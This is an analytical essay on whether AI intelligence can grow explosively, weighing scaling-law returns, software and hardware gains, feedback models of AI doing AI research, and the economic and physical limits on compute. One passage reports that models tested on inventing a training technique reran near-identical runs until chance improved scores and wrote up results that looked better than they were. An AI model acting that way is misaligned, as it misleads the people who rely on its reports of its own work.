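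Estimates of the software gain vary widely. Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of about 6-fold a year, with results across the Llama families ranging from 1 to 50. When they compare only the models with the best algorithms at each date, they get 9. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37. In the worked case, hardware would have to supply the whole tenfold rise if the software gain were 1, and no hardware growth would be needed if it were above 10.

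Much of this spread comes from the elasticity, because researchers don't observe software progress directly. They subtract compute's expected contribution from the total improvement and attribute the remainder to software. A lower estimated return to compute therefore leaves a larger remainder. Llama 3.1 had the lowest return of the three families, which implies a 20-fold software gain per year, compared with 4-fold for Llama 2. Combining a low elasticity from one study with a low software gain from another is a mistake, because it counts the pessimistic assumption twice.

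The time horizon has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If its elasticity with respect to effective compute is 0.454, that growth requires nearly 14 times as much effective compute each year. Software supplied a factor of about 3.5, which leaves a little under 4 for training compute. This is consistent with Genewein and colleagues' statement that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

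The faster pace since 2023 is harder to explain. A doubling time of 131 days is almost sevenfold growth a year, which at the same elasticity requires effective compute to grow about 70-fold a year. If training compute still grew fourfold, software would have to supply a factor of about 18. Reasoning methods may account for much of that. But with the elasticity of 0.62, software would have to supply only about a sixfold gain, close to the central estimate that Ho and colleagues make from the same model.

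### When software gains depend on scale

Dividing by a yearly software gain assumes that better software helps equally at every level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimating that some of the main advances saved much more compute in large models than in small ones. Two examples are the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's. By their account, frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained not much more than better hardware gave them.

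Fogelson and colleagues interpret this as software raising the exponent of the scaling law. Suppose that intelligence equals compute to the power 0.3 with the old software and 0.35 with the new. To match the new software running on a thousand units of compute, the old software needs about 3 times as much compute. It needs 10 times as much at a million units and 100 times as much at a trillion. Because the gain from software grows with compute, there is no single software gain to divide by.

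This helps the advocates because an exponent of 0.35 lowers the growth in effective compute needed to double intelligence from 10-fold to about 7-fold, and further advances of the same kind would lower it again. But it also means that some apparent software progress happened only because hardware was growing. A company that stopped adding hardware would keep the software gain it had at its current scale but miss the larger gains available at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

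Cunningham and colleagues say that the usual model, in which capability is software multiplied by compute, is misspecified. They describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden improvement in software would add little capability until compute increased, and a forecast that relied on better software to make up for a shortage of compute would be wrong.

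It is uncertain how closely real systems resemble the extreme case. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that software may change the return to compute itself, but they didn't have enough data to test this, so their estimate of 6 assumes that it doesn't. Fogelson and colleagues say that a rising exponent wouldn't change their results, which concern how smaller developers catch up with the frontier. But a rising exponent matters a lot for the hardware calculation, so the safest approach is to do that calculation twice, once with the full software gain and once with only the part that would remain if hardware stopped growing.

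### Software under logarithmic returns

A steady software gain lowers the required growth rate of hardware by the same amount every year if returns follow a power law, but it soon makes almost no difference if returns are logarithmic. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that intelligence doubles every year, starting at 100 times the effective compute at which it would be zero. Effective compute then has to grow 100-fold in the first year, 10,000-fold in the second and 100 million-fold in the third. If software becomes six times as efficient every year, hardware still has to grow about 17-fold, then 1,700-fold, then 17 million-fold.

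Software could keep supplying half of the required growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, only if its progress accelerated as much as hardware's. It would have to become 10 times as efficient in the first year, 100 times in the second and 10,000 times in the third, and hardware would have to match it each year. Because the requirement for effective compute is double-exponential, the requirement for hardware is also double-exponential if software improves at any constant rate. Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds under ordinary software progress, provided that returns are logarithmic on the scale that matters.

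If better software made the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute double every year, intelligence would also double every year on a fixed stock of hardware. The capability indices show no sign of this. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain per tenfold increase was slightly higher for Llama 2 than for the original LLaMA, then fell by two fifths with Llama 3.1, though they are suspicious of the last figure.

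## What happens when AI helps to build its own hardware and software

So far, compute has grown because people have designed chips, written software and paid for both. If AI systems do part of that work, the growth rate of effective compute will depend on how capable those systems are. Even if Thorstad is right that exponential growth in intelligence requires superexponential growth in compute, this might then not be an obstacle, because increasingly intelligent systems would help to supply the compute.

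### Two rules for feedback

A toy model shows how this could happen even with the returns curve that most favors Thorstad's argument. Suppose that intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute, I = ln C, and that AI does all the research that makes C grow. How fast intelligence grows then depends on what sets the growth rate of C.

One possibility, which we can call the level rule, is that compute's growth rate is proportional to intelligence: (dC/dt)/C = kI, where k is a constant. The left side equals d(ln C)/dt, and I = ln C, so dI/dt = kI. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially and compute grows double-exponentially, which seemed so hard to achieve without AI's help.

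Under the copies rule, compute's growth rate is instead proportional to total compute, so (dC/dt)/C = kC. This might happen if every extra unit of compute ran another AI researcher. The solution is C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t), where C₀ is the starting amount. Compute reaches infinity at t = 1/(kC₀), and intelligence does too, because the logarithm of compute also goes to infinity.

Both rules have precedents. The level rule has the same form as Kurzweil's preferred equation, dC/dt = kC ln C. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought that double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data.

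In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) supposed that computers add to "world knowledge" at a rate proportional to their speed, and that each addition multiplies their speed by a fixed factor. If we read world knowledge as intelligence and speed as compute, which Moravec himself didn't do, his model matches the copies rule. But his model describes how knowledge makes computers faster, whereas a returns curve describes how much smarter extra compute makes an AI system, so evidence for one relationship isn't evidence for the other.

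Moravec's reason for the multiplication was that independent innovations compound. If a new algorithm halves the computation a job needs, a new chip layout doubles what the same circuits can do, and a new process doubles the circuits that fit in a given space, the total gain is eightfold. He called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But his model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption, for example by letting speed grow only as e^√W, where W is world knowledge. When he made speed proportional to knowledge, the result was ordinary exponential growth.

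In the version Moravec thought most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. His equations imply that once computers contribute as much as people, the singularity is only as far away as the time people alone would take to double computer speed. If that time is 18 months, the singularity is about five years away when computers contribute a tenth as much as people. Progress at that point is just 10 percent faster than it would be without the computers' help, so someone who looked only at the growth rate could easily miss the feedback.

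The feedback from machines designing better machines can also be weak. In the Princeton CITP post where he calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, the computer scientist Ed Felten supposes that machine design is like chess, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its designs. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, reaching roughly T log T after time T, which is only slightly faster than growing linearly. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

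The table compares the three rules with steady growth. It measures intelligence in orders of magnitude of effective compute. In every column, intelligence starts at 10 and initially rises at a rate of 1 a year, so effective compute is growing at a rate of tenfold a year at that point.

| Time elapsed | No feedback | Felten's rule | Level rule | Copies rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
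| 5 months | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 1 year | 11 | 11.0 | 11.1 | – |
| 5 years | 15 | 15.5 | 16.5 | – |
| 10 years | 20 | 21.8 | 27.2 | – |
| 20 years | 30 | 36.4 | 73.9 | – |

Intelligence becomes infinite after 5.2 months under the copies rule, but takes almost seven years to double under the level rule. For about the first year, nobody could distinguish the level rule from Felten's rule or from no feedback.

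Power-law returns also make the level rule explosive. If I = C^a, compute's growth rate is proportional to C^a, so dC/dt = kC^(1+a), and compute reaches infinity at a finite date for every positive a. With the same tenfold start, that date is about ten months away for an exponent of 0.5, seventeen months for 0.3 and almost nine years for 0.05. Returns are sublinear in all three cases, so sublinear returns alone can't rule out superexponential growth once intelligence feeds back into compute. These dates all assume that k stays constant, meaning that research never gets harder.

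### Better researchers or more of them

The two rules give such different results because one makes research output depend on how good each AI system is, and the other on how many copies are running. A company with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many copies of its current system, or build a better system that needs ten times as much compute per copy and run the same number of copies as before, but not both.

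In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's argument relies on running more copies of AI researchers. Their growth model assumes by default that the number of these researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. They also distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

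One objection is that identical copies add less than new people do. A new colleague brings different ideas, training and background, while five runs of the same chatbot are unlikely to produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini answers with a thought experiment about a talented researcher called Ava. Copies of Ava would start out identical, but they could retrain and specialize, as engineers already do. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates as it grew. This answer is fairly convincing for a handful of Avas but less so for a company staffed entirely by them, since they would all have the same blind spots.

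A separate doubt is whether more copies can make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues against models that count only the total amount of research labour. Tadepalli's example is that if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

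In the toy model, the singularity comes later, but still comes, if additional AI copies add less than proportionally to research. Suppose that C units of compute do the work of C^γ researchers, with γ between 0 and 1. Compute's growth rate is then proportional to C^γ, so compute still reaches infinity at a finite date. With γ at 0.5, this takes 10.4 months instead of 5.2. The discount on additional copies matters much more when research gets harder as it advances.

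### When ideas get harder to find

Growth economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and recent papers apply it to AI software. As Ord sets it out, software efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 62 percent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

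If AI supplies all the labour, L is the amount of hardware H times the efficiency A of the software that runs on it. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate for efficiency of δ × H^λ × A^(λ−β). On fixed hardware, progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the gain from extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress slows down if λ is smaller than β.

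For example, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 15 percent, and if efficiency starts out tripling every year, it becomes infinite in about four and a half years without any new hardware. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 percent, so growth keeps slowing. Which of these happens can depend on how the dispute about copies is resolved. If effective AI labour is only the amount of labour raised to the power γ, the condition becomes γλ > β. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.7 in the first example reduces γλ to 0.49, just below β, so growth slows there too.

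A feedback loop that would slow down by itself can still amplify growth in hardware. If hardware grows exponentially and λ is below β, the equation implies that the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of hardware. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.9, if hardware doubles once a year, software efficiency would eventually double 3.5 times a year. Effective compute would then grow much faster than hardware but still only exponentially, which is too slow for intelligence to grow exponentially if returns are logarithmic.

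#### Tadepalli's two conditions

The standard equation treats a more capable AI system as if it were just more researchers. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Research requires every task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

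With fixed hardware and a fixed human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability each improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Rapid gains in capability alone let AI do more of those tasks, but spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly.

Tadepalli restates each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

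The return on capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023 and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that AI couldn't yet do. Adjusting for how well some tasks can substitute for others gives a return of 3.45.

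Both estimates are rough. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The return on efficiency exceeded 1 in 56 percent of draws, the return on capability in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws, which makes it the more likely bottleneck.

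Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the known gains in software depend on scale. The lowest estimate, about 9 percent a year, counts only the gains that don't depend on scale. Using it would cut the return on efficiency to about 0.1. An explosion on fixed hardware would then be impossible, because the larger gains would arrive only as hardware grew.

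### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. Because machine learning is an empirical subject, even a million AI researchers might make little progress without compute to test their ideas.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

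Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α sets the relative importance of K and L. The parameter ρ measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ) × K, however much thinking goes into research. When α is one half and compute stays fixed, progress could be at most about 6 times as fast as now if ρ is −0.4, 32 times if it is −0.2, and about 1,000 times if it is −0.1, and there is no limit if ρ is zero.

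Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought replies that such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that raising every researcher from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best would speed up progress about sixfold.

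Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each one requires. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing progress.

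This seems the strongest reply, because it removes the fixed input on which the objection depends. But it requires lessons from small experiments to hold at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the main advances save far more compute in large models than in small ones. If so, small experiments could easily miss them. The history is also less reassuring than it looks, because the largest experiments kept getting larger throughout that decade, which they could not do on fixed hardware.

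Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite such bottlenecks.

Under logarithmic returns, software progress would soon be too slow to sustain exponential growth in intelligence, even if its maximum pace were high. Suppose that software now becomes three times as efficient every year and could improve at most 32 times as fast. At that maximum pace, its efficiency would rise by about 15 orders of magnitude a year. If effective compute started ten orders of magnitude above the level at which intelligence is zero, and intelligence doubled every year, effective compute would have to grow faster than that after about fourteen months.

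The ceiling on the pace of software progress is proportional to compute, however, so new hardware would raise it. If hardware grew exponentially and ideas never got harder to find, the ceiling would also grow exponentially. Effective compute could then grow double-exponentially, and intelligence could grow exponentially on the logarithmic curve with only exponential growth in hardware. If ideas instead get harder to find at a steady rate, effective compute grows only exponentially. So Thorstad's inference from logarithmic returns to a need for superexponential hardware growth depends partly on his separate claim that good ideas become harder to find.

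### How long each generation takes

Ord's test for a singularity adds up the time a growing quantity spends passing through each level. For feedback equations, this test becomes the "blow-up condition". If a quantity A grows at the rate f(A), and f(A) always stays positive, the total time is ∫ dA/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. A singularity occurs when this total is finite.

The toy model can fall on either side of this line, depending on the rule. Under the copies rule, f(C) is proportional to C² and the total time is finite. Under the level rule, f(C) is proportional to C ln C, and the sum grows as ln(ln C), which increases very slowly but has no limit. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows the same boundary. A growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives double-exponential growth, but squaring either the logarithm or the whole bracket produces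 a singularity. With a plain power of x, an exponent of 2 produces a singularity after one unit of time and an exponent of 1.1 after ten.

These equations all assume that improvements feed back continuously. Under the copies rule in the table, intelligence would climb from 10 to 20 with about a thousandth of a second left before the singularity. But a better AI system can't help with research until it exists, and no one can design, train and test one in a thousandth of a second.

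Ord therefore models feedback as a series of separate cycles and calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. A singularity is possible only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity.

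In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster and take two years to double computer speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

A singularity requires generation times to fall quickly enough that their sum is finite. The sum is infinite if the nth generation takes 1/n years, but finite if it takes 1/n^1.01 years. The size of the gains hardly matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if capability rises by only 1 in the first generation, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. If it takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies capability by an astronomical and growing factor.

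We can apply this to the toy model by letting compute jump once per generation and making every generation equally long. Under the copies rule, each generation adds compute in proportion to C². Once compute is large, each generation roughly squares it, in suitable units, and so doubles its logarithm. The singularity disappears, and intelligence doubles every generation while compute grows double-exponentially.

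Growth under the level rule weakens too. Each generation now multiplies compute by 1 + kI, which adds only ln(1 + kI) to intelligence. This is nearly Felten's rule, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. If compute kept compounding between generations because factories and human engineers kept working, intelligence under the level rule would still grow exponentially. How a model treats the time between generations can therefore matter as much as its returns curve.

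Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly unless the model itself changed. Improving how a model is trained takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and the lead times for factories and power stations add to that.

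On one path that Ord considers plausible, growth is at first exponential, at the pace of human research. AI then shortens the generation time, which makes growth superexponential until the generation time reaches its minimum. After that, growth is exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally it levels off. If effective compute followed this path and intelligence grew with the logarithm of compute, intelligence would grow only linearly during the fast exponential phase.

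That could still be dramatic. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year. Starting at 10 in the table's "No feedback" column, intelligence would double in the first year, rise by half in the second and by a third in the third. This isn't exponential growth, because the percentage increase falls each year.

### How much AI research AI does now

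The models require an estimate of how much a better AI system speeds up research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tried to measure this directly by randomly assigning people one of two AI systems for the same task. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training for an existing model. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the AI system alone. This result comes from a pilot with a single task that had a clear measure of success.

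AI already does a large amount of research work inside companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the singularity would be less than half a doubling time away under Moravec's mixed model. More likely, an agent's workday is worth much less, or the work is of a different kind.

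eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* supports the second explanation at least. Much of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations, monitoring training and fixing research infrastructure, with little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and it rose along with the use of agents. But OpenAI's researchers also had much more compute, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the agents.

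In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. In Tadepalli's terms, capability is rising quickly, but the tasks that AI can't yet do could still delay the rest.

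Coming up with new methods may be one of those tasks. Epoch AI tested whether AI could match a real discovery that it had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

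Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. People therefore had to check everything, which is research work that AI hasn't taken over. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized the human technique and still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck too, although they say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

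This is only one discovery, and the experiment didn't vary the number of copies. But thousands of dollars' worth of experiments didn't make up for what these models lacked. That counts against the simplest form of the copies rule, in which any AI system is a researcher and more compute just means more researchers.

The benchmark trend in Tadepalli's estimate of capability may also overstate progress on real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a required success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The widening matters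 because Tadepalli's result uses only the horizon's growth rate, which a constant gap wouldn't affect.

Tadepalli's capability condition would still hold if the trend were slower. With the other inputs at their central values, the return on capability stays above 1 as long as the horizon doubles at least every 15 months, and on METR's tasks it doubles every 131 days. The efficiency condition barely holds. If efficiency grew 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, while research effort grew as before, the return on efficiency would fall below 1, and the loop would slow down unless someone kept adding hardware.

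## Whether the economy could supply the hardware

Someone has to pay for new hardware, so a required growth rate for hardware implies a required growth rate for spending. Cheaper compute reduces the bill:

Required yearly growth in spending = required yearly growth in hardware ÷ yearly gain in compute per dollar

If computing power has to triple in a year while the amount a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5, spending has to double. We can then calculate how long spending could keep growing like that before it reached a limit, such as the profits of the companies paying for the hardware or, at most, the world's total output.

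### How fast compute and spending are growing now

The figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power, in 2025 | 3-fold |
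| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Capital spending by the largest data-centre companies | 1.7-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

The figures are fairly consistent. If chips give 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, a 3.5-fold rise in training costs would raise training compute 5.2-fold, and a 1.7-fold rise in capital spending would raise the supply of new compute 2.5-fold.

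Training compute has therefore grown about twice as fast as the supply of new compute, which can't go on for long. If the largest training run used the equivalent of 1 percent of a year's new chips, and that share doubled every year, it would need all of them in under seven years. The leading developers have had room to expand so far because most AI compute belongs to other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. It illustrates the limit with two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they hold about 80 percent within five years and can then grow only as fast as the industry does.

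Growth in the supply of new compute may also be slowing. The supply grew roughly sixfold in 2023, then growth settled at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Three forecasts and their bills

To estimate when the money would run out, we can start from the capital spending that companies plan for 2026 and take present world output as the limit. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of roughly $740 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). World output is about $110 trillion, based on Epoch AI's statement that AI spending of $1 trillion a year would be almost 1 percent of it.

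The calculations below are not from either source. They assume that compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year and that spending has to grow in step with the amount of hardware. Software becomes three times as efficient every year in the first two rows and does not improve in the last. Both logarithmic curves start ten orders of magnitude above their zero point.

| Forecast | Hardware growth needed in the first year | Spending growth needed in the first year | When spending equals present world output | Rise in intelligence by then |
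|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponent 0.3, intelligence doubles yearly | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold | after 6 years | about 70-fold |
| Logarithm, intelligence doubles yearly | 3.3 billion-fold | 2.2 billion-fold | after less than 4 months | 1.2-fold |
| Logarithm, intelligence grows 2 percent a year | 1.6-fold | 1.06-fold | after 26 years | 1.7-fold |

#### A power law

The forecast in the first row needs only exponential growth in hardware, so Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to it. But the economy couldn't pay for that growth for long. Spending would pass world output in a little over six years, and the thousandfold rise that advocates have in mind would take ten years. In the tenth year, spending would be more than twenty times what the world now produces.

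World output is a generous limit, since people also need food and housing. If AI hardware could take at most a tenth of it, spending would reach the limit after about three years and four months. The choice of limit makes only a modest difference, because spending would reach a limit ten times higher less than three years later. If the starting figure were $1 trillion instead of $740 billion, to include everyone else who buys AI hardware, spending would reach the limit about four months sooner.

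The assumption about software matters far more. If software becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, spending would need to grow only 12 percent a year and would take more than forty years to reach present world output. Whether the economy can afford the hardware this forecast requires therefore depends mostly on how fast software improves.

A limit on spending would slow this kind of growth without ending it. Epoch AI notes that the stock of compute can keep growing for years on flat spending. The stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Companies therefore added about 13 million H100s' worth that year. If they had then frozen their spending while chips kept improving by 49 percent a year, the stock would still have doubled in 2026 and grown by almost three quarters in 2027. Its growth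 would eventually have settled at 49 percent a year. If software still tripled in efficiency each year and the exponent were 0.3, intelligence would then double about every eighteen months instead of every twelve.

That is still exponential growth on a constant budget, but it assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace when hardware slows down. This is doubtful if many software gains depend on scale.

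#### A logarithm

If returns are logarithmic, the same target becomes unaffordable almost at once. The hardware would cost more than world output before intelligence had risen by a quarter, and a world economy ten times as large would delay this by only about six weeks. If intelligence started two orders of magnitude above the zero point instead of ten, the cost would take about sixteen months to exceed world output. No plausible change to the other assumptions would make the forecast achievable, so in this case Thorstad's conclusion is right in practice as well as in theory.

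A slower target requires much slower growth in hardware, even if returns are still logarithmic. If intelligence grows by 2 percent a year, compute has to grow about 1.6-fold in the first year and about 2.5-fold a year by the time intelligence has doubled, 35 years later. That requirement is superexponential, but chip sales have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If software didn't improve, spending would have to rise by only 6 percent in the first year. If software kept tripling in efficiency and chips kept getting cheaper, spending wouldn't have to rise for about sixty years.

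A superexponential hardware requirement can stay affordable for decades, while an exponential one can become unaffordable within ten years. This doesn't help the case for an intelligence explosion much, because growth in intelligence of 2 percent a year is far too slow to count as one.

### Chips, electricity and credit

All this treats money as the only constraint, but buyers can't get more chips than factories have made, however much they spend. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, three components are the main bottlenecks, and all have been scarce since 2023. They are advanced logic dies, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the dies with data; and advanced packaging, which places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring so they can exchange data quickly.

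Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent, by value, of the world's supply of the memory and packaging those chips need, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding other customers. If their use of it grew 2.2-fold a year, in line with spending in the power-law case, they would need all of 2025's output after a little more than two and a half years. Growth in memory and packaging has to come from new factories, because there are almost no other customers left to outbid. Epoch AI reports that packaging was the worst shortage in late 2024 and early 2025.

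A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If hardware has to grow 3.4-fold a year, a company that starts building today has to plan for an industry almost thirteen times as large by the time the centre opens. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown at a similar pace, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. But the record doesn't measure total supply, because it can rise quickly while a few companies concentrate their chips in fewer places.

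Every new data centre also needs electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. OpenAI's entire data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier. The company's electrical capacity had been tripling each year while its computing power quadrupled, so better chips raised computing per watt by only about a third each year.

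If efficiency kept improving at that pace, the 3.4-fold hardware growth of the power-law case would multiply power demand by about 2.5 every year. Epoch AI says AI compute already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Six years at this rate would multiply that about 250-fold. Utilities would have to build the necessary power stations and transmission lines in those six years, which seems less likely than raising the money.

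Finding the money is already getting harder. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026, all of the five biggest spenders except Microsoft spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. The report counts SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, among the five. Partly because of worries about this spending, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30.

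These companies can borrow, so they can keep growing despite negative cash flow, but their growth now depends partly on lenders and shareholders. To stay on the power-law path, the four companies whose plans add up to $740 billion would have to spend about $1.7 trillion in 2027, but Quiroz-Gutierrez cites several banks that forecast only $1 trillion of AI-related capital spending that year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grew 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, which would be fast enough. The 70 percent annual growth at the largest data-centre companies would be too slow.

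Revenue from AI could persuade investors to pay for more hardware. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. One company can grow that fast by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI calculates that for the whole industry to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would have to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

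### The rising cost of Moore's law

If compute stopped getting cheaper, spending would have to grow even faster. Under the power-law forecast, it would then exhaust world output in about four years instead of six. Whether compute keeps getting cheaper depends partly on Moore's law, the historical tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years.

Keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more research. Thorstad cites the economists Bloom and colleagues, who estimated in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry made up for this by putting enormous amounts of extra labour and capital into research, which Thorstad calls unsustainable.

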